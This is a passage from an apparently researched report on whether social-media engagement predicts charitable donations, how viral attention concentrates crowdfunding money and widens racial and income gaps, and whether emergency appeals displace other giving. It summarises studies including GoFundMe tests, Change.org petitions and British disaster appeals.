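Lacetera and colleagues also studied whether sharing an appeal leads friends to give. If it does, a recommender that rewards shares is rewarding something useful even when the sharer gives nothing. The app's records from 2010 to 2012 looked encouraging, with about five extra pledges from friends or followers for every 100 original ones, mostly from contacts of users who had announced their pledges. But friends tend to resemble each other and hear about the same disasters, so they may give at the same time without influencing one another.

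The researchers switched the announcements on or off at random to separate influence from resemblance. They could use 25 of the 30 pledges. The app announced 13 users' pledges and kept the other 12 private. The 13 users had 2,275 friends between them. No friends in either group pledged, and Lacetera and colleagues concluded that the earlier pattern was probably due to resemblance.

The experiment found no sign of contagion, but it was too small to rule out a rate that would matter to a fundraiser. At the historical rate of five extra pledges per 100, the 13 announced pledges would have produced fewer than one extra pledge on average. Even if announcements had caused all the extra pledges in the old records, an experiment this size would have shown none about half the time.

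The app's records also bear on "slacktivism", the worry that a public gesture may replace real help. Users who announced their pledges deleted them more often than other users did. Among pledges by the same person, however, the announced ones were about 14 percentage points less likely to be deleted. Apparently, people who tended to back out also tended to announce their pledges, and announcing a pledge may have made them more likely to keep it. But users chose which pledges to announce, so they may have announced the ones they cared about most.

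### More clicks, fewer gifts

When GoFundMe hid goal progress on its fundraiser pages in August 2025, more people clicked the donate button but fewer completed a gift, The NonProfit Times reports. Goal progress was one of the few elements that mattered when the company hid parts of these pages. GoFundMe Pro's *Visible goals fuel donor behavior* does not mention clicks, but it reports that removing the progress tracker from campaign pages that month reduced conversion by 7.2% and donations by 9%, both statistically significant.

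The share of clickers who went on to give must therefore have fallen by more than 7.2%. In a made-up example, 200 of 2,000 visitors click the button when the tracker is visible, and 100 of those who click give. Without the tracker, 206 click and about 93 give. The share of clickers who give falls from 50% to about 45%, a relative drop of about 10%.

GoFundMe Pro believes that visible progress reassures donors that others support the campaign and gives them a sense of urgency. That would explain the lost gifts but not the extra clicks. Perhaps some visitors clicked the button to look for the information missing from the page, then left when they didn't find it. A model trained to predict button clicks would have given a higher score to the page that raised less money.

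Pressing a donate button is much closer to giving than liking a post is, yet even this signal predicted the wrong result. An error of 7% or 9% could reverse the order of two appeals that raise similar amounts, but it wouldn't put the dog rescue ahead of the surgery, which raises four times as much. The test also compared two versions of the same page, which is a different problem from choosing between campaigns, as a recommender does. Organisers who tune their pages to attract clicks might make this mistake repeatedly. GoFundMe has not published the number of visitors or the size of the increase in clicks.

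### Likes and money from the same people

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) recorded both likes and donations for the same appeals, though in a survey and not a live feed. The study tested whether a language model could write donation appeals as well as people can. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans saw six short posts styled like those on X, each for a different cancer charity. Participants could press like, neutral or dislike for each post, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The researchers passed the donations on to the charities.

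People tended to give more to the posts they liked, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between reactions and money was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orders match perfectly. If both quantities followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that the better-liked of two posts also got more money about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a rough guide, because three buttons and ten cents produce many ties.

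Ratings of persuasiveness predicted donations somewhat better, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38. Participants rated whether each post was convincing, gave a compelling reason to consider donating, and made them want to donate. These ratings unsurprisingly predicted giving better than a like button did, but they still left most of the variation in donations unexplained.

On average, the posts written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 received more likes and raised more money than the human ones, so choosing between the two sources by likes would have picked the one that raised more. In the first experiment, where the human writers were students trained in behavioural science, the AI posts received an average of 14.2% of the available bonus each, compared with 12.7% for the human posts. The gap was wider in the second experiment, where the human writers were members of the public competing for a $10 prize.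 There, the AI posts averaged 13.3% and the human posts 10.5%.

Likes were a less reliable guide to how tailoring affected donations. Posts were tailored to the reader's own age, sex, politics and religiosity, tailored to a different kind of person, or generic. In the second experiment, well-tailored posts got more likes than generic ones and raised more money (13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1%). Posts tailored to the wrong audience got fewer likes than generic ones but raised almost the same amount (11.0%). Readers seem to have disliked being mistaken for someone else, but not to have given less because of it.

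The correlation of 0.26 could be too low or too high as an estimate for a real feed. It compares one person's reaction with the same person's gift, and both are erratic. A recommender can average the reactions of thousands of people, and those averages may track total gifts more closely. All six charities also fought cancer, so they were unlikely to differ in appeal and gift size as much as a fundraiser for a dog and one for a hospital bill. In a feed, those larger differences could strengthen the correlation or reverse it.

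The survey also made giving unusually easy. Participants were spending a bonus they had just received, and nine in ten gave some of it away in the first experiment, whereas almost nobody who sees an appeal on Facebook gives. Caffier and colleagues therefore measured how people divide money among appeals once they are considering a gift, but for a recommender it is most important to predict whether somebody scrolling past will stop and give at all.

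### Outrage, sharing and signatures

The language that attracts shares seems to differ from the language that attracts commitment. In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) studied 24,785 petitions on Change.org and almost 1.3 million X posts that linked to them. Signing a petition costs no money, but it takes more effort than liking a post, because the person has to leave X and fill in a form on another site.

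The researchers used software to score each post for moral outrage and three other kinds of language: agency (words about acting and reaching goals), group identity (words such as "we" and "us"), and prosocial language (words such as "generous"). They then compared petitions whose posts contained more or less of each. In the table, 1 means no relationship, figures above 1 mean more reactions or signatures, and figures below 1 mean fewer.

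| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Agency | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Group identity | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Prosocial language | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

When people expressed more outrage in posts sharing a petition, the posts got more likes and reposts, but the petition didn't get more signatures. The other kinds of language studied were linked to more signatures but made little difference to likes or reposts. This pattern held after the researchers controlled for the petitions' own content. A recommender that learned from likes and reposts would favour outrage over the language most closely linked to signing.

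Yet reposts predicted signatures well overall, with a coefficient of 1.54, far higher than that of any kind of language. Leach and colleagues estimated that outrage helped petitions by spreading them (1.03), but that for a given number of reposts, angrier posts were associated with slightly fewer signatures (0.98). The two effects roughly cancel out. So on this evidence, reposts help predict signatures, but a prediction based on reposts alone would be too high for angry posts.

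All of these results are correlations. Change.org invites people who have just signed a petition to share it, so signatures may cause reposts as well as result from them. A famous case will also get many of both, even if neither causes the other. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they counted all of a petition's signatures, including those from people who never saw it on X.

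This result is about signatures, so applying it to donations requires a further inference. Leach and colleagues cite earlier work that links prosocial words to contributions on crowdfunding sites, so the language associated with signatures may also be associated with donations. Outrage probably matters less to the typical fundraiser. A campaign for a legal defence or the victims of an attack may express a lot of it, but a request for help with surgery usually doesn't. When people react to a surgery appeal in ways that spread it without raising money, they may be responding to something else, such as an amusing picture of a dog.

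### How good a proxy is engagement?

Engagement is a weak but useful proxy for donations. Likes correlated with gifts in both of Caffier and colleagues' experiments, reposts correlated with signatures on Change.org, and the allocation that drew more clicks in Germany did no worse on donations. However, one change in GoFundMe's test raised clicks while lowering gifts, and the petitions suggest that outrage can increase shares without increasing signatures. Choosing appeals by engagement is therefore probably better than choosing them at random, but probably much worse than choosing them by a good prediction of gifts.

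A simple model shows how much worse. Measure each appeal's engagement and gifts in standard deviations above or below the average, and suppose that both follow a bell curve with correlation *r*. Then

*expected gifts* = *r* × *engagement*

If the correlation between engagement and gifts is 0.26, an appeal three standard deviations above average on engagement will be only about 0.8 standard deviations above average on gifts. Choosing the top-ranked appeal by engagement therefore achieves about a quarter of the improvement over a random choice that perfectly predicting gifts would achieve. If averaging over many viewers raised the correlation to 0.6, ranking by engagement would achieve 60% of that improvement.

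Counting likes and other reactions doesn't measure how much people give. In the German data, the average donation was €87 but the median was €30, so a minority of large gifts accounted for much of the total. One person can give a hundred times as much as another, but a recommender that counts reactions will treat their likes the same. Some recommenders do model the size of gifts. Counting reactions also misses gifts made weeks later by another route, which may have been most of the extra gifts in Germany.

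Engagement should therefore predict donations best between similar appeals that ask for similar sums, or when a recommender is looking for people who might care about a particular appeal. It should be least reliable when very different causes compete for the same slot, as they constantly do in a social feed. No study here measured both reactions and total gifts across a wide range of real causes, so we don't know how often feeds wrongly rank appeals like the dog's above appeals like the surgery's. A feed that predicted gifts better would correct that error, but it would still rank the surgery above the malaria charity, which most viewers prefer once they have compared all three.

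## How does viral attention change who receives donations?

Most campaigns reach few people beyond those their organiser already knows. A few become viral appeals, which spread mainly because viewers and recommenders share them beyond the organiser's contacts. Scientific American's *Crowdfunding Isn’t Enough in a Crisis* compares two examples. Brandon Stanton, who runs the popular project Humans of New York, opened a GoFundMe campaign for Kasson, a young man who had lost his sight in an attack. Since late 2021, nearly 23,000 people have given it more than $675,000. A single father whom the article calls Jim asked for $2,000 to avoid eviction after a medical crisis, and nobody gave.

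Kasson's donors gave about $29 each, less than the average gift to an ordinary medical campaign. *A cross-sectional study of social inequities in medical crowdfunding campaigns* (Kenworthy, Dong and colleagues, 2020) found an average gift of $84 in a random sample of 637 medical campaigns drawn from GoFundMe in 2016. Kasson's campaign raised so much because it had so many donors, and the number of donors is also what a recommender can most easily change.

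### How unequal the results are

Concentration is the share of all donated money that goes to the best-funded campaigns. Political sociologists Lukk and Schneiderhan analysed nearly two million GoFundMe campaigns for their book *GoFailMe* and found that the top 5% received about half of the money. On average, a campaign in the top 5% raised about 19 times as much as one outside it. Their article gives no dates for these campaigns. GoFundMe called the book "rife with misconceptions".

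*Primary Health Conditions Among Medical Crowdfunding Campaigns in the United States* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer dataset of 122,682 campaigns, all medical, that began between May 2022 and May 2023. It counts each campaign's gifts for 90 days. Among campaigns with a goal and at least one gift, the median campaign asked for $10,000 and raised $2,207. The mean amount raised was $5,133, more than twice the median, because a minority of campaigns raised far more than the rest.

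Yu and colleagues don't report what share of the money the top 5% of campaigns received, but their mean, median and quartiles imply roughly 36% to 41% if the logarithms of the sums raised follow a bell curve. In the same data, the 755 campaigns that met their goals and raised over $50,000 each made up 0.7% of all campaigns and received at least 6.5% of the money. Donations may well be less concentrated among medical campaigns than across GoFundMe as a whole, which also hosts appeals after disasters and attacks.

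Only 9.2% of the campaigns in the 2022–23 data reached their goal, the same percentage as in Kenworthy and colleagues' 2016 sample. Lukk and Schneiderhan put the figure at about 17% for American health and emergency campaigns. *A Comparison of Online Medical Crowdfunding* covers 3,396 campaigns in Canada, Britain and the United States, and reports that about a third succeeded in each country. *Holistic Influence of Multimodal Medical Crowdfunding Affordances on Charitable Crowdfunding Outcome* reports that only 39 of 1,261 charitable medical projects, or 3%, succeeded. Reaching the goal is a poor measure of success in any case because, according to Kenworthy and colleagues, organisers tend to ask for what they think people will consider reasonable, which may be much less than they need.

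Estimates of how many campaigns raise nothing differ even more. The figure was 2.3% in the 2016 sample and about a third for medical campaigns in 2020, according to Scientific American. In the 2022–23 data it was at most 8.5%, the share that Yu and colleagues excluded for having no goal or no gifts. The pandemic may have brought in many inexperienced organisers in 2020, but some of the variation probably comes from how researchers find campaigns. GoFundMe doesn't release a full list, so researchers rely on its search pages, which Kenworthy and colleagues warn tend to show popular, recent and nearby campaigns first. Organisers may also delete failed pages before researchers can count them.

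### How an early lead grows

Some campaigns raise more because they make a better case or because the organiser has richer friends. Others raise more by luck, through cumulative advantage, in which success so far makes further success more likely.

Chance can decide which of two equally needy families receives more donations. Suppose both open identical campaigns on the same morning, and an aunt happens to see one at lunchtime and gives $50. The site ranks campaigns partly by how recently people gave, so it moves this one up the list, where more strangers see it and two of them give. The page now shows three donors, which reassures the next visitors. Some of them share it on Facebook, and their friends' reactions raise it in the feed. By evening, this family has twelve gifts and the other has one.

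A simple mathematical model, known as an urn model, shows how far this can go. If the two campaigns have received *a* and *b* gifts so far, then

*chance that the next gift goes to the first campaign* = *a*^*g* / (*a*^*g* + *b*^*g*)

where *g* measures how strongly past gifts attract new ones. When *g* is 1, each campaign attracts gifts in proportion to those it already has. Starting from one gift each, the eventual split is then equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and everything, and one time in five, one of two identical campaigns ends up with more than 90% of the gifts. When *g* is above 1, one campaign eventually gets almost all of them, and chance decides which. When *g* is below 1, an early lead helps for a while but the split drifts back towards even. A ranked list could push *g* above 1 if a small lead in recent gifts is enough to win a top place, and the top places get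 most of the attention.

To measure the effect of an early lead, researchers have to assign it at random. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes how the sociologists Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil did this on four websites. On Kickstarter, where people fund creative and commercial projects, they chose 200 new projects that had no backers and gave 100 of them, picked at random, a percentage of their goal. Of the projects that received this first donation, 70% later attracted money from somebody else, compared with 39% of the others. The first donation raised the average number of later donations from 1.11 to 2.49.

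The researchers got similar results when they rated product reviews as "very helpful" on Epinions and gave awards to Wikipedia editors. After 14 days, the boosted reviews had 14.9 further positive ratings on average and the others had 11.4. Adding a dozen signatures to petitions on Change.org had a weaker effect. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues ran another experiment on that site with 400 petitions. The more signatures they added at the start, the more people signed later, but the effect was small.

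A second Kickstarter experiment tested whether a bigger lead helps more. Projects received either nothing, 1% of their goal from one donor, or 4% from four donors. Of these projects, 32%, 74% and 87% respectively later received money from others. The difference between the one-donor and four-donor groups was not statistically significant, and van de Rijt and the other researchers concluded that the benefit of early support diminishes. They doubted that cumulative advantage could create extreme inequality without differences in quality or some structural advantage. In the urn model, diminishing returns suggest that *g* was below 1. The evidence is limited, however, because the test counted how many projects received any further money, and 74% of those with one donor already did, which left little room for improvement.

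Kickstarter also ranks projects by popularity, according to *Psychological Determinants of Investor Motivation in Social Media-Based Crowdfunding Projects*. The first donation may therefore have worked by making a project more visible, by reassuring the people who saw it, or both. Kickstarter backers often expect a product in return and want some sign that a project will succeed. Someone paying towards a stranger's surgery may care less about such signs.

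### Money that arrives all at once

Donations prompted by viral attention often arrive within days. In September 2015, newspapers and social media around the world carried a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy who had drowned, lying on a Turkish beach. The Syrian war had been going on for more than four years. Alabama Public Radio (2017) reports that the Swedish Red Cross's campaign for Syrian refugees received about $3,850 a day in the week before the photograph appeared and about $214,300 a day in the week after. The daily amount fell to about $45,400 in the second week and $6,500 after six weeks, so more than four-fifths of the money from the first two weeks came in the first. But the number of people signing up to give monthly rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and hardly any of them had cancelled by January.

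The photograph helped other charities as well. EBA (2016), a publication of Sweden's expert group on foreign aid, reports that the Red Cross and Save the Children each received 2 million kronor (about $225,000) in a single day, and that almost every organisation working with refugees noticed the surge. The picture of one child raised money for a very large group of people, whereas donations on a crowdfunding site usually go to the person pictured.

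Celebrities can start a burst too. Science Friday's *The GoFundMe Healthcare Plan Doesn't Work* (2022) reports that the actors Mila Kunis and Ashton Kutcher raised $20 million for Ukraine in a week. About 9,000 medical campaigns, each raising the 2022–23 median, would together raise the same amount.

The Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014 was almost ideally suited to a feed that ranks posts by the reactions they get. People filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads, then named friends who had to do the same within 24 hours or give money to fight ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The ALS Association, an American charity, received $100.9 million between 29 July and 29 August, compared with $2.8 million in the same period of 2013, and put the final total at $115 million. An attempt to repeat the challenge the following summer raised a tiny fraction of that.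 In 2025 students at the University of South Carolina revived the format for a mental health charity and it spread widely again, so people seem to have stayed more interested in the challenge than in ALS.

Anger can have the same effect. In spring 2025, after a video spread of a white woman in Rochester, Minnesota, who had used a racial slur against a five-year-old Black child at a playground, supporters gave her more than $700,000 through the crowdfunding site GiveSendGo. The local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, raised about $340,000 for the child's family. Many donors were presumably giving to show which side they supported, so the totals are a poor guide to what either recipient needed.

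When one event dominates the news, victims of another can miss out on aid. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. A year earlier, at a quieter time for news, the networks had covered a similar Indian storm that killed 250 people, and its victims did receive relief. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether this pattern held across 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002.

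The worst disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that coverage increases relief. The researchers therefore looked at what else was in the news. The Olympics don't affect how much harm an earthquake in Peru does, so if relief falls during the Games, competition for attention is the likely reason. To estimate how crowded the news was, they also measured how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three stories each day.

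*Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017), a blog post, quotes an estimate that a disaster during the Olympics was 5% less likely to make the news and 6% less likely to receive relief. The effects were larger for disasters that were only just newsworthy. Another post, *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, reports that a disaster when the news was most crowded needed six times as many casualties as one when it was quietest to have the same chance of relief. The type and location of a disaster also affected coverage. To have the same chance of being covered, a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and an African disaster had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe.

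Eisensee and Strömberg studied decisions by government officials, who may respond to the news differently from private donors. Their data end before Facebook existed, so their results show that human editors can produce very uneven attention without a recommender. Attention was still uneven in the 135 million articles that Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed, which were published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that a disaster's coverage abroad rises strongly with the number of deaths, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires get more coverage than floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

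### Who gains and who loses

Several studies have compared how much money different groups of medical campaigns raise on GoFundMe. *Impact of Medical Conditions and Area Deprivation on Fundraising Success*, by Doerstling, Engelhard and colleagues, covers 89,645 American campaigns from 2010 to 2020. For *Network Replication of Inequality in Medical Crowdsourced Funding*, Igra (2020) paid online raters to judge the race and ethnicity of the beneficiaries of 2,618 campaigns collected in 2019. The table gives differences in money raised after the researchers adjusted for other campaign features.

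| Comparison | Difference in money raised | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Least deprived quarter of US counties, compared with most deprived | 48% more | Doerstling and colleagues |
| Campaigns that mention cancer, compared with those that don't | 25% more | Doerstling and colleagues |
| Mention of endocrine disease, such as diabetes | 11% less | Doerstling and colleagues |
| Mention of a mental health disorder | 8% less | Doerstling and colleagues |
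| Black man compared with white man, same goal, Seattle | 34% less ($6,389 and $9,708) | Igra |
| Hispanic man compared with white man, same goal, Seattle | 35% less ($6,322 and $9,708) | Igra |
| Black beneficiaries in Canada, Britain and the US | 11.5% less | *A Comparison of Online Medical Crowdfunding* |
| Male beneficiaries compared with female, same countries | 5.9% more | *A Comparison of Online Medical Crowdfunding* |

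The estimates for Black beneficiaries have the same direction but differ threefold in size. The studies cover different countries and control for different variables, so a precise figure would be misleading.

Residents of poorer places start fewer campaigns and raise less with each one. The most deprived quarter of counties has 6.7% of the American population but started only 3.8% of the campaigns that Doerstling and colleagues collected, and received 2.5% of the money. The least deprived quarter has 56% of the population and received 70% of the money, more than three times as much per resident. Gizmodo reports a similar pattern in 2020, when the lowest-income areas started about 20% of campaigns but raised about 12% of the money. Greater need doesn't seem to offset this disadvantage. People in states with more medical debt and less insurance start more campaigns, but their campaigns are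 less likely to succeed, according to Science News' *Medical crowdfunding rarely helps those who need it most* (2022).

The gap between illnesses may reflect what donors think of the patients. Doerstling and colleagues suggest that people see diabetes as preventable and therefore less deserving of charity. In the 2022–23 data, the median cancer campaign raised $2,880 and the median diabetes campaign $1,290. News coverage may also matter. In *Patterns of Online Medical Crowdfunding in India*, which covers 2020 to 2022, COVID-19 campaigns came closer to their goals than campaigns for any other illness, and the median one raised 45% of its goal. In the later American data, the median COVID-19 campaign raised $1,815, less than the median for all illnesses. The data come from different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

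Kenworthy and colleagues found that appeals for children received about a third more gifts than appeals for adults, but that each gift was about $18 smaller. The researchers suggest that appeals for children spread further, reaching people who feel sympathy but don't know the family well enough to give much. Igra also found that campaigns for children were shared more but didn't receive more gifts per share.

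### Would the gaps exist without recommenders?

Most of these gaps could arise without a recommender. People tend to befriend others of similar income and race, so a patient with poor friends will raise less than one with rich friends, even if every friend sees the appeal. Donors may also prefer to help some groups over others. Either cause would produce unequal results from a chain of emails or a collection at work.

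Igra's study is the most direct test of whether Black patients raised less because fewer people heard about them. Organisers for Black beneficiaries had more Facebook friends than organisers for white ones, and sharing did not differ by race or ethnicity, which is evidence against this explanation. Black beneficiaries still received about 13% fewer gifts, and the average gift was about 27% smaller.

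Igra then estimated how much of this came from likely donors' incomes, using the income of each racial group in the organiser's area. An analysis of donors' surnames supported this approach. It suggested that over 70% of donors to Black beneficiaries were Black and 77% of donors to white beneficiaries were white. Income explained the difference in the number of gifts to Black beneficiaries, but only about a fifth of the difference in the size of those gifts. For Hispanic beneficiaries, income left much of the shortfall in the number of gifts unexplained. Donors of every race and ethnicity tended to give the largest gifts to white recipients and the smallest to Black ones. This is consistent with discrimination, but donors may also have been closer to some recipients than to others.

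In Igra's models, doubling a city's median income is associated with about 26% more money but nearly 20% fewer shares. People in poorer cities seem to share appeals more readily, perhaps because they can't afford to give. A feed that ranked campaigns by shares could therefore help poorer places, while a site that ranked them by past donations would tend to favour richer ones. The choice of ranking affects who gets the money as well as how much a site raises.

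The gaps also don't depend on a few viral campaigns. Igra found them after removing the only viral campaign in the sample, which had 100,000 shares, more than five times as many as any other. Doerstling and colleagues' results hardly changed when they capped the largest totals at $1 million, or at various lower levels down to $100,000. No campaign in Kenworthy and colleagues' sample raised more than $45,000, yet Black beneficiaries received about $22 less per gift. Beneficiaries of colour also received fewer gifts, and adjusting for the organiser's number of Facebook friends made little difference.

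Organisers' contacts and donors' preferences probably account for much of the inequality between groups. But recommenders may add to it, because ordinary campaigns also appear in ranked feeds and lists. Random promotion on Qingsongchou greatly increased what strangers gave, and in simulations, changing the ranking rule could make the distribution more equal or less equal. If a site ranks campaigns by past donations, a small difference in the wealth of organisers' friends could lead to a larger difference in how much attention their campaigns get from strangers.

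Recommenders are more likely to matter for the largest sums, since few people have 23,000 personal contacts. Even for those sums, the effects of contacts and recommenders are hard to separate. Scientific American attributes much of Kasson's success to Stanton's large following, which existed before the campaign. Facebook and Instagram then determined which of those followers saw the appeal and how many other people did.

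Public data can't show how much of a difference in donations comes from the feed and how much from donors' means or preferences, because they include shares and gifts but not views. In an invented example, two campaigns have 300 shares each, but one receives 60 gifts and the other 40. At least two explanations fit these numbers. If 5,000 people saw each campaign, 1.2% gave to the first and 0.8% to the second, and the difference would come from donors' means or preferences. If the feed showed the first campaign to 6,000 people and the second to 4,000, 1% gave in both cases, and the difference would come from the feed.

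Kenworthy and colleagues ask for counts of page views, which would distinguish these two cases for people who reached the fundraiser's page. To trace the whole path from post to donation, researchers would also need Facebook's records of how often it showed each post and whether the viewers were friends or strangers. Even in complete records, donors' bias could appear as a lack of views. If early viewers give less to Black patients, a recommender that learns from donations may show those patients' campaigns to fewer people later. A lottery like Qingsongchou's could separate donors' bias from a lack of views if the site also recorded who saw each campaign.

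## Does money raised by viral appeals add to giving or displace it?

A viral appeal takes money from other causes only if its donors would otherwise have given that money to them. When that happens, the ranking that promoted the appeal affects which causes lose donations as well as which ones gain them. The appeal's own records can't be used to tell whether this has happened, because they look the same either way.

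Suppose a donor named Ana plans to give $500 this year, with $300 going to a food bank in June and $200 to a refugee charity in December. In March the refugee charity's video goes viral, and she immediately gives the charity $100. Whether that $100 is new money depends on what she gives during the rest of the year.

| | March: refugee charity | June: food bank | December: refugee charity | Year's total |
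|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $0 | $300 | $200 | $500 |
| New giving | $100 | $300 | $200 | $600 |
| Displacement | $100 | $200 | $200 | $500 |
| Time shifting | $100 | $300 | $100 | $500 |

Displacement, also called crowding out, means that a gift to one cause reduces giving to another. Time shifting means that a gift comes earlier or later than it would have, with no change in the total. A researcher who stopped counting in April would record $100 of new money whether the gift was new giving, displacement or time shifting. A researcher who saw the refugee charity's accounts for the whole year, and no other charity's, would notice time shifting but could not tell new giving from displacement.

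Ana could also cut her gift to the food bank by only $40. The displacement rate, the amount other causes lose for each extra dollar the appeal receives, would then be 40%. To measure this rate, researchers need dated records of gifts to many charities over many months, and few exist.

### What happens after an emergency appeal

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses records of this kind from the Charities Aid Foundation, which runs accounts that British donors use to give to any registered charity. The records cover 107,559 donors and 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. In that period the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for 13 large aid charities, launched six appeals on national television and radio. The paper compares giving in the 20 weeks after each appeal with giving at other times, adjusting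 for trends, seasons and holidays.

| Weeks after the appeal | The committee and its members | All other charities |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 381% above normal | 10% above normal |
| 5–9 | 54% above | Below normal |
| 10–14 | 12% above | Back to normal |
| 15–19 | Back to normal | Back to normal |
| All 20 weeks | 71% above | 0.8% below, not a reliable difference |

(The 71% is lower than a plain average of the rows above it because the researchers averaged logarithms, which plays down the early spike.)

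Total giving from the accounts rose by almost 7%. If the disaster money had come entirely from other charities, their income would have fallen by 4.5%, and a fall that large is inconsistent with the data. The estimated fall was 0.8%, which implies that about 18% of the disaster money came from other charities, but the data are also compatible with no displacement.

The time shifting was unexpected, because it happened at charities that weren't making an appeal. Donors sent them money early and then gave less for some weeks. Convenience doesn't explain this well, because people who gave to both kinds of charity in the first five weeks were less likely than usual to do so on the same day (42%, compared with 52% in ordinary periods). Sarah Smith suggests in the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022) that thinking about a disaster reminds people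 of their other causes. If so, the reminder works only on people who give to disaster appeals, because account holders who never did so didn't increase their other gifts.

Britain's two big annual telethons, which raise about as much as most of the disaster appeals, also increased total giving. Other charities received more in the weeks after a telethon, and no later drop offset that gain within the ten weeks studied. Appeals can apparently bring in new money without a sudden catastrophe.

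However, these donors were unusually generous, with just over half among the top tenth of British donors by amount given. They also can't take money back from their accounts, so part of the increase may have come from money they would eventually have given to charity anyway, too gradually for the study to detect. And the records don't include gifts made by other means, such as cash.

*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) covers a much larger share of a country's giving. It combines US tax records for each ZIP code with the paths of 327 fatal tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. Tornadoes are unpredictable and affect small areas, so the researchers could examine how giving changed elsewhere in the same state, more than 20 miles from the path. Donations there rose by $2.21 million per death, with a standard error of $1.09 million, so the true figure could be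 close to zero or above $4 million.

A rise in total giving means that donors don't have a fixed charity budget, but they may still have cut some of their other gifts. If residents had given the victims $3 million and cut other gifts by $0.8 million, the total would still have risen by $2.2 million. Deryugina and Marx therefore checked the income of charities near these donors and found no drop. In an earlier version of the paper, they could reject displacement rates above 16%. Neither version would detect a cut in gifts to a charity in another state.

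The tax records cover only people who itemise their deductions, who make up about 30% of households but account for 84% of individuals' donations. The result is therefore more representative of dollars given than of donors. Deryugina told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the data did not allow a breakdown by income. Surveys cover a broader group, and in one, nearly 80% of American households said their disaster gifts had not affected their other giving. Deryugina and Marx point out that people may be reluctant to admit cutting back.

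### Do similar causes take money from each other?

Scharf and colleagues' theoretical model gives a condition for when an appeal costs other charities money. It assumes that people give for the satisfaction of giving, and that an appeal makes each pound given to its own charity more satisfying. Donors then give more in total, but a larger share goes to the appeal. It follows from the single-period version of the model that

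*gifts to other charities* are proportional to *P*^(*s* − *e*)

where *P* is how much a donor must give to get one unit of satisfaction, *s* is how readily one charity can replace another as a source of it, and *e* is how strongly total giving responds when *P* falls. Other charities lose only if *s* is larger than *e*. Suppose an appeal lowers *P* by 10% and *e* is 1.5. If *s* is 3, gifts to other charities fall by about 15%. If *s* is 1.2, they rise by about 3%.

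The model predicts more displacement between similar causes, because two famine charities can presumably replace each other more readily than a famine charity and an opera house can. In a laboratory experiment that supports this, Reinstein (2007), *Substitution Between (and Motivations for) Charitable Contributions*, estimated that when something raised a person's gifts to one charity by a dollar, their gifts to the others fell by 37 cents. Charities with similar purposes, such as UNICEF and CARE, competed more strongly.

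The evidence from real giving is less consistent. In *Does fundraising create new giving?*, Meer (2017) studied matching grants on DonorsChoose, where an outside funder adds to each donation to certain teachers' requests. Eligibility depended only on recorded features of a request, so Meer could separate the effect of the match from hidden differences between classrooms. Matched requests generally raised more, and similar requests without a match did not lose money, either at the time or later, even though these are about as similar as causes can be. But the records cover only one site and don't show whether its donors gave less elsewhere.

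After the British disaster appeals, the clearest loss was at health charities, which have little in common with overseas relief. Their donations were 5% below normal over the 20 weeks, while international charities outside the committee gained in the first five. The researchers tested six categories of domestic charity, so one apparent loss could be chance. In the German Facebook experiment, the possible losses were instead at similar children's charities, but the estimates were very imprecise. *The Altruism Budget*, a review by Gee and Meer (2019) quoted by Deryugina and Marx, calls the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for altruism "decidedly mixed".

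Laboratory experiments may overstate displacement because participants typically divide a small sum among a few charities on one occasion, whereas a donor at home can pay for an extra gift by eating out less. Field studies may understate displacement because their records omit some of the donor's other gifts.

### Regular donors and occasional ones

People who give nothing to other causes have no gifts to displace, which probably explains much of the difference between Reinstein's main estimate of 37% and the 80% found among people who kept giving to both charities.

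Reinstein (2009), in *Does One Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?*, looked for the same pattern in a survey of about 3,500 American households' giving in 2000, 2002 and 2004. Households that gave more to one type of charity tended to give more to the others too, as one would expect if some are richer or more generous, so Reinstein compared each household's giving across years. In years when large givers (those who had declared over $1,000 in donations for 1998) gave more than usual to religion, they tended to give less than usual to everything else, with a correlation of −0.10. The correlation for small givers was +0.08.

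Both correlations are weak, and they can't be converted into cents lost per dollar. A negative correlation is good evidence that gifts compete, but a positive one is poor evidence that they don't, because a pay rise increases all of a household's gifts at once and hides displacement. A positive correlation among small givers may mean that they respond to each appeal as it comes, or that someone in the household has started a job where colleagues often collect for causes.

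Scharf and colleagues' donors were also mostly large givers, yet they showed little displacement. The difference may lie in what prompted the gifts. The household survey covers year-to-year changes in giving for any reason, including routine decisions to switch charities. A disaster appeal is unusual, and people may find extra money for it that they wouldn't for a routine request.

People who start giving to one cause may also start giving to others. Households in the survey that began giving to health charities were more likely to start than to stop giving to basic-needs charities in the same period. If viral appeals recruit first-time donors, they could therefore increase giving well beyond the first gift.

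### What GoFundMe's first-time donors show

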